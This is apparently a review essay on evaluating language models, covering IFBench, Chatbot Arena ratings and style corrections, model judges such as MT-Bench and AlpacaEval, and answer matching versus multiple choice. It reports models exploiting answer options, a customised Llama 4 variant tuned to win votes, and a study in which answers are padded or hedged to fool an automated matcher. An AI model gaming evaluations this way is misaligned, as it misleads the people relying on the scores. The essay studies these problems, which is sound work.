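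Contradictory constraints might explain part of it. The program that generates the tasks doesn't check whether a task's constraints conflict, and the ice hockey example already has an awkward pair, since the German for "tournament" is "Turnier". Conflicts are probably more common when every constraint applies to the same text, and a model can then lose points on a task that nobody could do well.

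### Are the constraints contrived?

IFBench includes constraints that hardly anyone needs, such as using only words with a prime number of letters. Pyatkin and colleagues, who created the benchmark, concede that their constraints may seem "unnatural or contrived". They say this is because they included only constraints that a program can check, and many of the constraints that real users set are hard to verify.

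Ai2 responded to the objection in a blog post in May 2026. It granted that each constraint might seem arbitrary on its own, but argued that together they resemble ordinary requests, in which people often ask for several things at once and missing one can ruin the answer. It also pointed out that the prompts come from real conversations. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently, said in the post that IFBench felt closer to real use than earlier tests of instruction following.

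The defence is only partly convincing. The tasks come from real users, but the researchers added the constraints afterwards, and the users usually hadn't asked for anything like them. Prompts in IFBench also have at most two added constraints, so they are a weak test of whether a model can keep track of many demands. The defence is more convincing for the ordinary constraints. People do set word limits, and if another program has to read the model's output, an answer in the wrong format is useless however well the model understood the request.

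A better argument for the odd constraints is that IFBench measures something that general tests miss. According to figures in Ai2's post, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the same on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. But Gemini scored 77.1% on IFBench, while Claude Opus 4.7 and two smaller Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%. Jackson's explanation is that training for coding or tool use, where most developers put their effort, rarely improves skill at these constraints.

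IFBench doesn't just repeat the results of the general tests, which is evidence of discriminant validity. But this doesn't show that it measures how well models follow intent. To judge that, it would help to know whether people who use both Gemini and Claude find that Gemini does what they ask more often.

### How Artificial Analysis uses IFBench

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its index in 2025. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company runs each of 294 questions five times, checks the responses using the official code with loose scoring, and reports the average score per prompt. Repeating the questions reduces the effect of chance in the model's responses but can't make up for the small number of questions.

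Ai2 wrote in its post that IFBench, unlike most benchmarks, had not yet saturated, so its scores could still distinguish the best models. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index because of saturation. This is a little surprising because the leading models' scores had varied widely in May. The company still runs the test on new models and publishes the results.

In November 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page with 83.3%, followed by an earlier Grok model and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. The 0.4-point gap amounts to about one question, so it gives no reason to prefer any of the three models. The best score in May was also 82.9%, so the top score has barely risen in six months. The remaining questions may be very hard or have faulty checks, or developers may no longer think this kind of precision is worth training for.

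## The case for judging the whole response, by people or by models

Researchers who favour judging the whole response argue that much of what users want can't be checked with an answer key or a short program, so a person or a model has to read the response and decide whether it served the request. For example, a reader can notice that a response about the first ice rink names the wrong builder, an error IFEval's program can't detect.

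Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, illustrated this with an MMLU question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, which was trained only to predict text, and Vicuna-13B, which the researchers had trained further on conversations, both correctly answered that the money supply increases. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated that the money supply increases, while Vicuna-13B explained the effects on interest rates, prices and jobs. An exam with only the first question would have given both models the same score.

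Zheng, Chiang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%, but its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates responses out of 10, rose from 2.74 to 5.95. MMLU did not capture most of the change, though they acknowledge that the model may partly have learned a style that GPT-4 rates highly.

Some supporters of judging the whole response rely on large numbers of ordinary users to judge it, and others on a model.

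### Blind votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-known source of human votes is Chatbot Arena, a website that the research organisation LMSYS opened in April 2023 and that was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a request and sees responses from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of rising standards among these voters, points out that hiding the names stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

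*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that asks users to compare responses because it's hard to get many strangers to apply the same grading scale. One person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9, but both can choose the response they prefer. The site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and Arena now claims more than 82 million votes.

The best argument for these votes is that the voter wrote the request. The voter knows why they want to skip Friday's meeting, while a hired reader has to guess. This argument holds only if the voter needed the response. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out models, and someone who asks how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry" probably doesn't need to know. Even a voter who needs an email written usually votes before sending it and finding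 out whether it worked.

The votes may now be closer to ordinary use. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons. The resulting votes have counted towards the rankings since May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. These votes come from conversations already under way and more often involve long or difficult requests, coding and instruction following.

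### How votes become ratings

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a strength and predicts the result of any comparison from the difference between two strengths. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer finds the strengths that make the actual votes as probable as possible. Arena then converts them to the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess. On that scale the same formula becomes:

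P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A has a rating of 1,400 and model B has 1,300, the exponent is −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56. A should therefore win 1/1.56 ≈ 64% of comparisons, and B about 36%. If a model C has a rating of 1,200, the formula predicts that A will beat it 76% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

Arena originally used Elo's own method, which adjusts ratings after every game. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of a language model stays the same between votes. Chiang and colleagues switched to the Bradley-Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates.

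The number of votes limits how precise a rating can be. If a model wins about half of 3,000 comparisons, the standard error of its win rate is √(0.5 × 0.5/3,000) ≈ 0.9 percentage points. That is roughly 6 rating points, so a lead of 5 points could easily be luck.

The ratings are also purely relative. A vote for "both are bad" can't lower both models' ratings, because the formula uses only the difference between them. If every model became equally worse at doing what people ask, the ratings would stay the same.

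### Do voters check the facts?

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students rejudge a random sample of comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which response, and they looked up factual claims. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. Two students agreed with each other on 90% of the comparisons with one weaker model and 79% with the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute the lower agreement with voters mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

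These percentages are inflated because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the comparisons. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the time according to voters and 89.4% according to one of the students. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked it at random at those rates would agree 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75% of the time. The voters and this student agreed 72.8% of the time. The other pairings of voters and students agreed more often than chance, but mostly by small margins. A single vote therefore seems weak evidence of which response was better.

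Thousands of unreliable votes can still produce a good ranking. Random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50% but usually leave the order of the models intact. Consistent mistakes are more serious. If voters tend to miss errors in confident, well-formatted responses, collecting more votes won't remove that bias.

There is some evidence of such a tendency. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a "concerning bias" in the ratings of answers with factual errors. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning response had invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. The 52% is hard to interpret, because picking between two responses at random would produce disagreement only half the time. The choice of votes or the handling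 of ties may explain part of the figure. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that free votes are poor.

### Length and style

In August 2024, Arena's researchers tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Claude ranked so low. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that voters liked long responses with a lot of formatting. They added the difference in length to the Bradley-Terry model, along with the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. The length term is:

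length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the combined length makes it proportional, so responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates how much extra length helps a response win, whichever model wrote it. A model's rating reflects the part of its success that the regression doesn't attribute to length.

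GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models after this correction, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie for first place on hard prompts. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

The correction could remove too much. Li and colleagues note that working through a problem step by step may make a response both longer and better, and their method can't fully separate length from quality. Formatting can also be part of what the user wants. A list may help someone comparing three phones, but headings would be out of place in an email declining a meeting. A single correction for all requests treats these cases alike. Publishing both rankings is still useful, because if a model drops sharply in the corrected one, much of its popularity probably comes from presentation.

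Arena has since developed a similar correction for sentiment. In May 2026, it also corrected the votes from ordinary chats for two other biases. Voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

Developers can also train a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model under an "Experimental" label. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised "to optimize for human preference". The operators released more than 2,000 comparisons involving this version and added the public version to the site. According to Surge AI, when a user asked the customised model for the time, it replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no straight answer.

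### The dispute over private testing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Arena of favouring a few large companies. They examined data on 2 million comparisons and found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten. A company could publish the best variant's score and keep the others secret. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which develops competing models, and the study grew out of Cohere's experience of entering models on the site.

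Testing many variants can raise a score even if none of them is an improvement. If the variants' scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best one is roughly:

best score ≈ average score + c × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores, and c is about 1.5 for 10 variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The advantage therefore depends heavily on s. Singh and colleagues give two results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both results can't be right for the same spread of scores.

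LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add only about 11 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, explains that this estimate is for identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck. The estimate is plausible, since a standard error of 6 points multiplied by 2.2 gives about 13 points.

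Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They entered the same small Cohere model twice under different names, and it scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores didn't show a real difference. But this doesn't answer the complaint that a company could publish the higher score and gain four places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

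LMArena argued that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. It also pointed out that fresh votes after release gradually remove the effect of luck. Both points are reasonable, but fresh votes won't correct the score of a variant that won because voters like long, impressive responses, since new voters will probably share that taste. The dispute over private testing therefore raises the same question of whether the votes reflect what people need.

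Singh and colleagues also complained about unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a model on different amounts of it. Without Arena data, the model beat Llama-3.1-8B on 23.5% of prompts in Arena-Hard, a test built from Arena requests. When 70% of the training data came from Arena, it won on 49.9%. Its MMLU score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%, so the gain was specific to the kind of conversation that Arena collects.

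LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses a model judge and so can't show what human voters would prefer. It also disputed researchers' claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the site's data, putting the figure at 40.9%. Much of the disagreement over these figures is about what counts as open. The 8.8% covers only models whose developers release everything, and adding open-weight models brings the researchers' total to about 39%.

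LMArena also denied that its policy was unstated, pointing out that it had published rules in March 2024 for testing unreleased models. It said any company could submit several variants. Willison was disappointed that the site's first replies didn't address the incentive to test dozens of variants and hide the weaker scores.

The rules have changed since then, but companies can still do this. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allows a company to test several variants privately, and Arena shares the results only with that company. Scores from private testing remain preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. A company that wants a ranking before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had asked, but it has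 not adopted their main recommendation to publish every score.

### MT-Bench and the first model judges

A developer who trains a new version of a model every day can't wait for thousands of human votes on each one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues therefore proposed using models as judges instead. Comparing two responses reveals small differences more easily than scoring each one separately, but the number of model pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 4,950 for 100.

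MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics, and each question has a follow-up. For one question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, and for the follow-up it has to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program could check the letters, but not whether the post was still engaging. GPT-4 scores each of the 160 responses out of 10, and the model's result is the average.

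GPT-4 was an obvious choice of judge in 2023 because it was the strongest model available, and Zheng, Chiang and colleagues expected its training on human feedback to have given it preferences like people's. It was also the most consistent of the three judges they tried. When they swapped the order of two very similar responses, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for an early Claude model. To limit the effect of position, they ran every comparison in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

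They then compared GPT-4's choices with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. The results for the first question in each conversation were:

| | Ties left out | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% |

The first column, which people often quote as proof that GPT-4 judges as well as a person, leaves out ties. That removes about a third of the comparisons, presumably the harder ones. Correcting for chance also lowers the figures. If guessing would give 33% agreement, then 66% agreement amounts to a kappa of about 0.49. Newer judges have similar results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the best had a kappa of 0.51.

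GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but this can happen without GPT-4 being a better judge than they are. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer response A. A judge that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 75% of the time, while two randomly chosen people will agree only 0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 63% of the time. The judge agrees more often because it matches the majority's preference, which is little help to a user in the minority.

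When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers also showed them its reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they missed, or it may just have been persuasive.

### AlpacaEval and its correction for length

AlpacaEval compares each model with the same baseline model, which avoids comparing every pair of models. A model judge reads both responses to each request, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Its developers checked the judge against 20,000 human judgments, but a model could still raise its score by writing longer responses.

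*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a regression, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises. The first step is to collect the judge's preferences between the tested model and the baseline as usual. The second is to fit a logistic regression that predicts each preference from the model, the request and the difference in length:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = model effect + request effect + length effect

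The third step sets the length effect to zero and recalculates every probability to estimate what the judge would have preferred if the responses had been equally long. The final score is the average of these corrected probabilities.

Suppose that for one request the model effect is 0.2, the request effect is −0.1 and the length effect is 0.5. Then z is 0.6, and the model has a 65% chance of winning. Without the length effect, z is 0.1 and the chance falls to 52%, so most of the model's advantage on this request came from its longer response.

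After the correction, AlpacaEval's ranking of models was closer to Chatbot Arena's. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, rose from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favor long responses. If they had favored them as much as the judge did, correcting only AlpacaEval's ranking should have made the two rankings less similar. The higher correlation suggests that the judge favored long responses more than the voters did.

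### Arena-Hard

Many Arena requests are too easy to separate good models, so Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult ones. Its creators selected requests for seven qualities, including complexity and the need for specialist knowledge (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). GPT-4 then compared each response with one from an earlier version of GPT-4. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), the judge first writes its own answer to the request, which gives it something to check the two responses against.

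Using GPT-4 as the judge again made sense in 2024 because the researchers wanted to predict Arena's rankings, and Arena-Hard's rankings agreed with those 98.6% of the time. This is much higher than the agreement on individual MT-Bench comparisons because ranking models is easier than judging each comparison correctly. A judge can misread many responses and still put a strong model above a weak one after 500 requests.

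The 98.6% figure is also only as meaningful as Arena's own ranking. If voters and GPT-4 both reward impressive formatting, their rankings can agree closely for the wrong reason. That agreement may also not hold for a model trained on Arena data. Arena-Hard can therefore predict the rankings of ordinary models well even if LMArena is right that it was a poor test of the models that Singh and colleagues trained.

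### What a judgment costs

Running Arena-Hard in 2024 cost about 20 dollars per model, or 4 cents per request. Developers usually pay for a judge by the token. If a judge compares two 2,000-token responses for each of Arena-Hard's 500 requests, it reads 2 million tokens of responses, which would cost 2 dollars at an assumed price of 1 dollar per million. The full bill would be higher, because the judge also reads the requests and its instructions, and the developer pays for any reasoning it writes.

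People are far more expensive if they read carefully. The students who checked Arena's votes took three to five minutes per comparison, so 500 comparisons would take 25 to 42 hours. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the work would cost roughly $500 to $830, or $1.00 to $1.67 per comparison. Specialists such as doctors would charge much more.

Arena avoids this cost because its visitors vote in return for free use of the models. But a developer can't ask them to spend five minutes checking a response, and can't choose what they ask about. A company that wants to know whether its assistant explains surgery correctly to trainees may learn more from a few dozen careful judgments by doctors than from thousands of Arena votes.

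## Does choosing the right answer predict writing one?

Careful human judgments are expensive, so it would be convenient to use exam scores instead. This would work only if models that pick the right option also write the right answer when they see no options, and if models that write right answers also write responses that people want. Researchers have tested both links, but they have much better evidence about the first.

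### Picking is an easier task than writing

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, put the difference formally. Let Q be a question and A_Q the set of all its correct answers, in every acceptable wording. A model that sees only Q writes a response R, and the evaluator has to decide whether R belongs to that set:

R ∈ A_Q

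In a multiple-choice test, the model sees Q with one correct answer, a, and several wrong ones, and the evaluator only checks whether R = a. The model therefore only needs to distinguish a from those particular wrong answers, which it may be able to do even if it can't produce a or any other correct answer itself. On one MMLU-Pro question, DeepSeek-V3 picked the right option but answered incorrectly when given the question without the options.

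Chandak and colleagues also compare the difficulty of the tasks by imagining perfect solvers. A perfect checker, which can tell whether any answer is right, could pass every multiple-choice test by checking each option. A perfect picker couldn't replace the checker, because it works only when one of the options is right. If a question has a single correct answer, a perfect writer could also replace the checker, by writing that answer and comparing it with the one being checked. But a checker might have to test an enormous number of possible answers to find a correct one.

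For questions with one right answer, writing the answer is in principle at least as hard as picking it. Only experiments can show how much letting a real model pick inflates its score on a real exam.

### Answering without the question

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set, or on half of the test set if there was no training set, and tested it on items it hadn't trained on.

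| Test | Guessing | Options only | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and its second version offers one true and one false answer. The last column puts tests with different numbers of options on the same scale, where 0% is guessing and 100% is a perfect score:

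(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The correct answer is easier to guess from the options alone in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro is meant to be harder. This is probably because GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's wrong answers, which may differ in style from answers that people wrote. The classifier reached 61% on an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model.

Removing such clues is difficult. Models could often answer HellaSwag, a test of common sense, without seeing the question, so other researchers made a cleaned-up version called GoldenSwag. Models that were simply prompted with the options scored lower on GoldenSwag, but the trained classifier got 93% on it, compared with 87% on the original.

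These results show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses them when it takes the exam normally. The classifier had trained only to use these clues, and without that training the same model got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also read the question may answer it without using the clues. Subtracting 41 points from a model's MMLU-Pro score therefore wouldn't measure its real knowledge.

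Choosing the right option without seeing the question can also take some skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the reasoning that models wrote when they saw only the options, and found them trying to infer the missing question. If the options are Paris, Lyon, Marseille and Nice, a model might guess that the question asks for the capital of France. It would still need to know that the capital is Paris. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that answering without the question isn't always a flaw. But a user who types a question doesn't supply options, so skill at using them won't help the model there.

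### Reasoning with the options in view

Models that write out their reasoning have more opportunity to use the answer options. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. The gain must have been smaller for OpenAI's o3, which scored 77.3% without them.

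Some gain from adding options is inevitable, because a model that doesn't know the answer can guess. Raman and colleagues allow for this by comparing the model's score with options to the score it would get by guessing on every question it couldn't answer without them. Suppose a model gets 60% without options and 90% with four. Guessing on the remaining 40% would add 10 points, for an expected score of 70%. The other 20 points come from using the options in some way that works better than random guessing.

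One innocent explanation for the gap is that models work out a nearly right answer and then choose the closest option. Raman and colleagues found this in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. They may have overstated the gap, because they used a program to mark the free answers. They kept only questions whose correct answers the program could process, but it might still reject a right answer phrased in an unexpected way.

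They also found a partial remedy, which is to show the model the options only after it has reasoned. Multiple choice then remained a good proxy for its performance without options. This works best when the model can't reason again after seeing the options. Most reasoning models reason again automatically, though Alibaba's Qwen3 models let the evaluator switch reasoning off.

### Checking a written answer against the key

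Answer matching avoids the problem by giving the tested model the question without the options and having it write an answer. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the written answer and the reference answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Unlike an ordinary model judge, the matcher doesn't have to work out the right answer.

Chandak and colleagues first tried this on MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can reliably check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. They took the answers that Qwen2.5-7B wrote to the hardest problems and used the program's verdicts as the truth. They then measured how well other methods agreed with those verdicts, question by question:

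| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, no reference answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher | 0.98 |

An invented example shows how multiple choice can do so badly. Suppose a model writes the right answer to 52 of 100 questions and picks the right option on 76. On 29 questions it picks the right option but writes a wrong answer, and on 5 it writes the right answer but picks a wrong option. The two results agree on the other 66. Scott's pi averages the two success rates, which gives 64%, so chance agreement is 0.64² + 0.36² ≈ 0.54. Pi is then (0.66 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.26. In this example, the model picked the right option but wrote a wrong answer in 29 of the 34 disagreements, or about 85%, which is also roughly the share in the actual study.

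When the model had to judge each option separately, and got credit only for accepting the right one and rejecting all the others, it scored about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But the two methods' agreement on individual questions, measured by pi, was only 0.43. Judging options separately often credited the model on different questions from the ones it could answer in writing, so the similar averages don't show that one method predicts the other.

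In the table, the reference answer alone raised DeepSeek-V3's agreement from 0.72 to 0.98. The small Qwen matcher did nearly as well with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion. Comparing an answer with the key is evidently much easier than deciding whether it's right without the key, though not for every task. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, a checker only has to look for the loop, whereas comparing the answer with the key may require deciding whether two networks have the same structure, which can be hard when they are large.

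### The human study

Answers in law or biology are rarely expressions that a program can compare, so Chandak and colleagues had people grade 800 responses that four leading models gave to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The graders spent more than a minute on each response and used web search and calculators. They also noted whether each question was specific enough to answer without its options and had only one correct answer. The analysis covers the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that met both conditions.

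The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and even the small Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. When the stronger judges erred, they were too generous over 80% of the time.

This comparison somewhat favours answer matching. Few people can grade questions across so many specialist subjects unaided, so the graders compared each response with the reference answer, just as a matcher does. If the reference answer is wrong, the human and the matcher will probably make the same mistake, and a judge that works out the correct answer will score lower as a result. Wang, Ma and colleagues had to correct hundreds of errors in the MMLU questions they reused, and some may well remain. But these errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, especially as the result on MATH was so similar.

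### Rankings and cost

A test can be wrong about many questions and still rank models correctly, as Arena-Hard does when it predicts Chatbot Arena's rankings. Chandak and colleagues therefore compared the rankings of 17 models under multiple choice and answer matching, and found that several models changed position. Small commercial chat models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose when they had to write their answers. R1 Distill Llama 70B, an open model trained on a larger model's outputs, fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some of the changes were statistically significant, but not all of them are meaningful, since a score of 60% on 126 questions has a standard error of 4.4 points.

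Scores also fell without answer options. On GPQA Diamond they dropped by more than 20 points, and the best model in the study got about 60%. Chandak and colleagues conclude that removing the options can make an exam that looks too easy useful again. The leading models have improved a great deal since that 2025 study, so the benefit may be smaller now.

Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, even though it adds a second model and even when that matcher was DeepSeek-V3. With the smaller Llama 4 Scout, it could cost less. Most of the expense comes from the text the tested model writes, since the matcher only has to read and judge a short answer. Models wrote more when they were given options. They usually solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't on the list, they tried again or went through the options one at a time.

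### Which questions qualify, and can models cheat?

Answer matching works only for some questions. Many exam questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", depend on their options. After Chandak and colleagues removed questions that were too vague or had several right answers, less than half of the set remained, and it leaned towards science and mathematics. The method is also unsuitable for summaries, translations and most other long writing. An email declining Friday's meeting, for example, has no reference answer for a matcher to check it against.

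Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether a model could fool the matcher, which Chandak and colleagues had not done. Two models answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond in three ways meant to fool it: padding the answer, putting the right answer first and contradicting it later, and hedging between answers when unsure. Four models acted as matchers, including the two that had written the answers.

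The tricks usually lowered the scores. In one question about the light that lithium atoms emit, the normal answer was that the wavelengths were one-ninth of hydrogen's. The hedged answer was only that they were shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, so a strict matcher could reasonably reject it.

The experiment's average scores can hide how often the matcher wrongly accepts hedged answers, because hedging can also make a model spoil answers it would have got right. A better measure is how often hedging turned a fail into a pass. On GPQA Diamond, when the matcher could only mark answers right or wrong, this happened on 0% to 9% of questions, depending on the models and the type of question. When it could award partial credit, hedging raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, so evaluators should probably prefer right-or-wrong verdicts.

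The choice of matcher affected scores more than the tricks did. Google's very small Gemma 2 2B gave far higher scores than the other matchers and sometimes marked every answer in a set correct. Khatore and colleagues used fixed instructions, whereas a model in training would have thousands of attempts to learn which wrong answers a matcher accepts. Until someone tests models trained this way, Chandak and colleagues' advice to report a multiple-choice score as well seems sensible, because a very high score only under answer matching would be suspicious.

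### From right answers to responses people want

A good matcher can show that a model can identify the blood vessel that supplies the glands that control calcium, but the doctor in the earlier example wanted a paragraph that a trainee could understand. Asking for long answers seems to test something different, even when the questions are the same. *Can Multiple-choice Questions Really Be Useful in Detecting the Abilities of LLMs?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models on four sets of questions in Chinese and English, and found a relatively low correlation between the models' multiple-choice answers and their long ones.

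OpenAI's results suggest how far exam scores and human preferences can diverge. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback, the method OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. The model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a collection of exams before this training and 74.0% after. Scores on some individual exams changed more. The score on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the score on SAT mathematics, for university applicants, fell from 91.4% to 86.2%.

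People's preferences can change far more with the same kind of training. In the experiment by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good responses. So part of GPT-3's problem was that it produced the wrong kind of text, which examples could partly fix.

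These two experiments used different models, and neither compared exam scores and preferences for the same pair. OpenAI considered comparing the two versions of GPT-4 on free-response questions, but decided it would be hard to do fairly because its way of collecting answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. This difficulty matters because following instructions is much of what users need, and it had barely affected the multiple-choice score. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured both exam scores and preferences on one model, LLaMA-7B. The ratings of its responses rose far more than its MMLU score, though a model gave those ratings.

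A model's test scores may be poor predictors of how well it helps people, even when they want only the right answer. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) gave people 396 questions from MMLU and had them find the answers by talking to one of two language models. The model's accuracy on its own failed to predict how accurate people were with its help, and the differences were significant in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Exam questions are complete and carefully worded, but a person talking to a model may leave something out, misread the reply or ask a follow-up question that changes the course of the conversation.

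### Studies that find a close link

Some researchers have found that exam scores predict human ratings quite well. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) compared four Llama 2 chat models on 160 standard benchmarks and tasks. They also had more than 2,000 people compare the models' responses with those of GPT-3.5, using over 11,000 single requests and 2,000 longer conversations. Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings, and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology, were among the best predictors.

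The study included many people and requests but only four models, all from the same family and differing mainly in size, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models tend to be better at most things, so almost any two measures of quality will rise together in such a group. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a meaningless test has a 1 in 24 chance of producing the same order as the human ratings. Among 160 independent meaningless tests, about seven would do so by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the small sample limits how far their predictions apply to other models.

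The exceptions are more relevant to intent. Scores on most benchmarks did not correlate with ratings for "language assistance". In one request from this category, the user wants "I need you to stop parking in my space" to sound friendlier. Like the email about Friday's meeting, this task requires little knowledge but a good sense of what the user wants.

Two smaller studies also report high correlations. *Pearson's correlation*, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), r was 0.86 between scores on a set of exams and people's ratings of responses to 47 translated MT-Bench questions. For models that process audio, *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports an r of 0.851 between scores on a large benchmark and users' overall satisfaction. That study had human ratings for only seven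 models, so by the usual approximation the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98. Its researchers suspected from users' comments that benchmarks measure different qualities from the ones people care about.

Researchers can also design a benchmark for high correlation from the start. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) aims to build one that ranks models in the same order as a chosen human preference, such as perceived helpfulness. Such a benchmark could forecast preferences cheaply. It wouldn't necessarily measure what makes a response helpful, and a forecast based on today's models might fail for a new model with different strengths.

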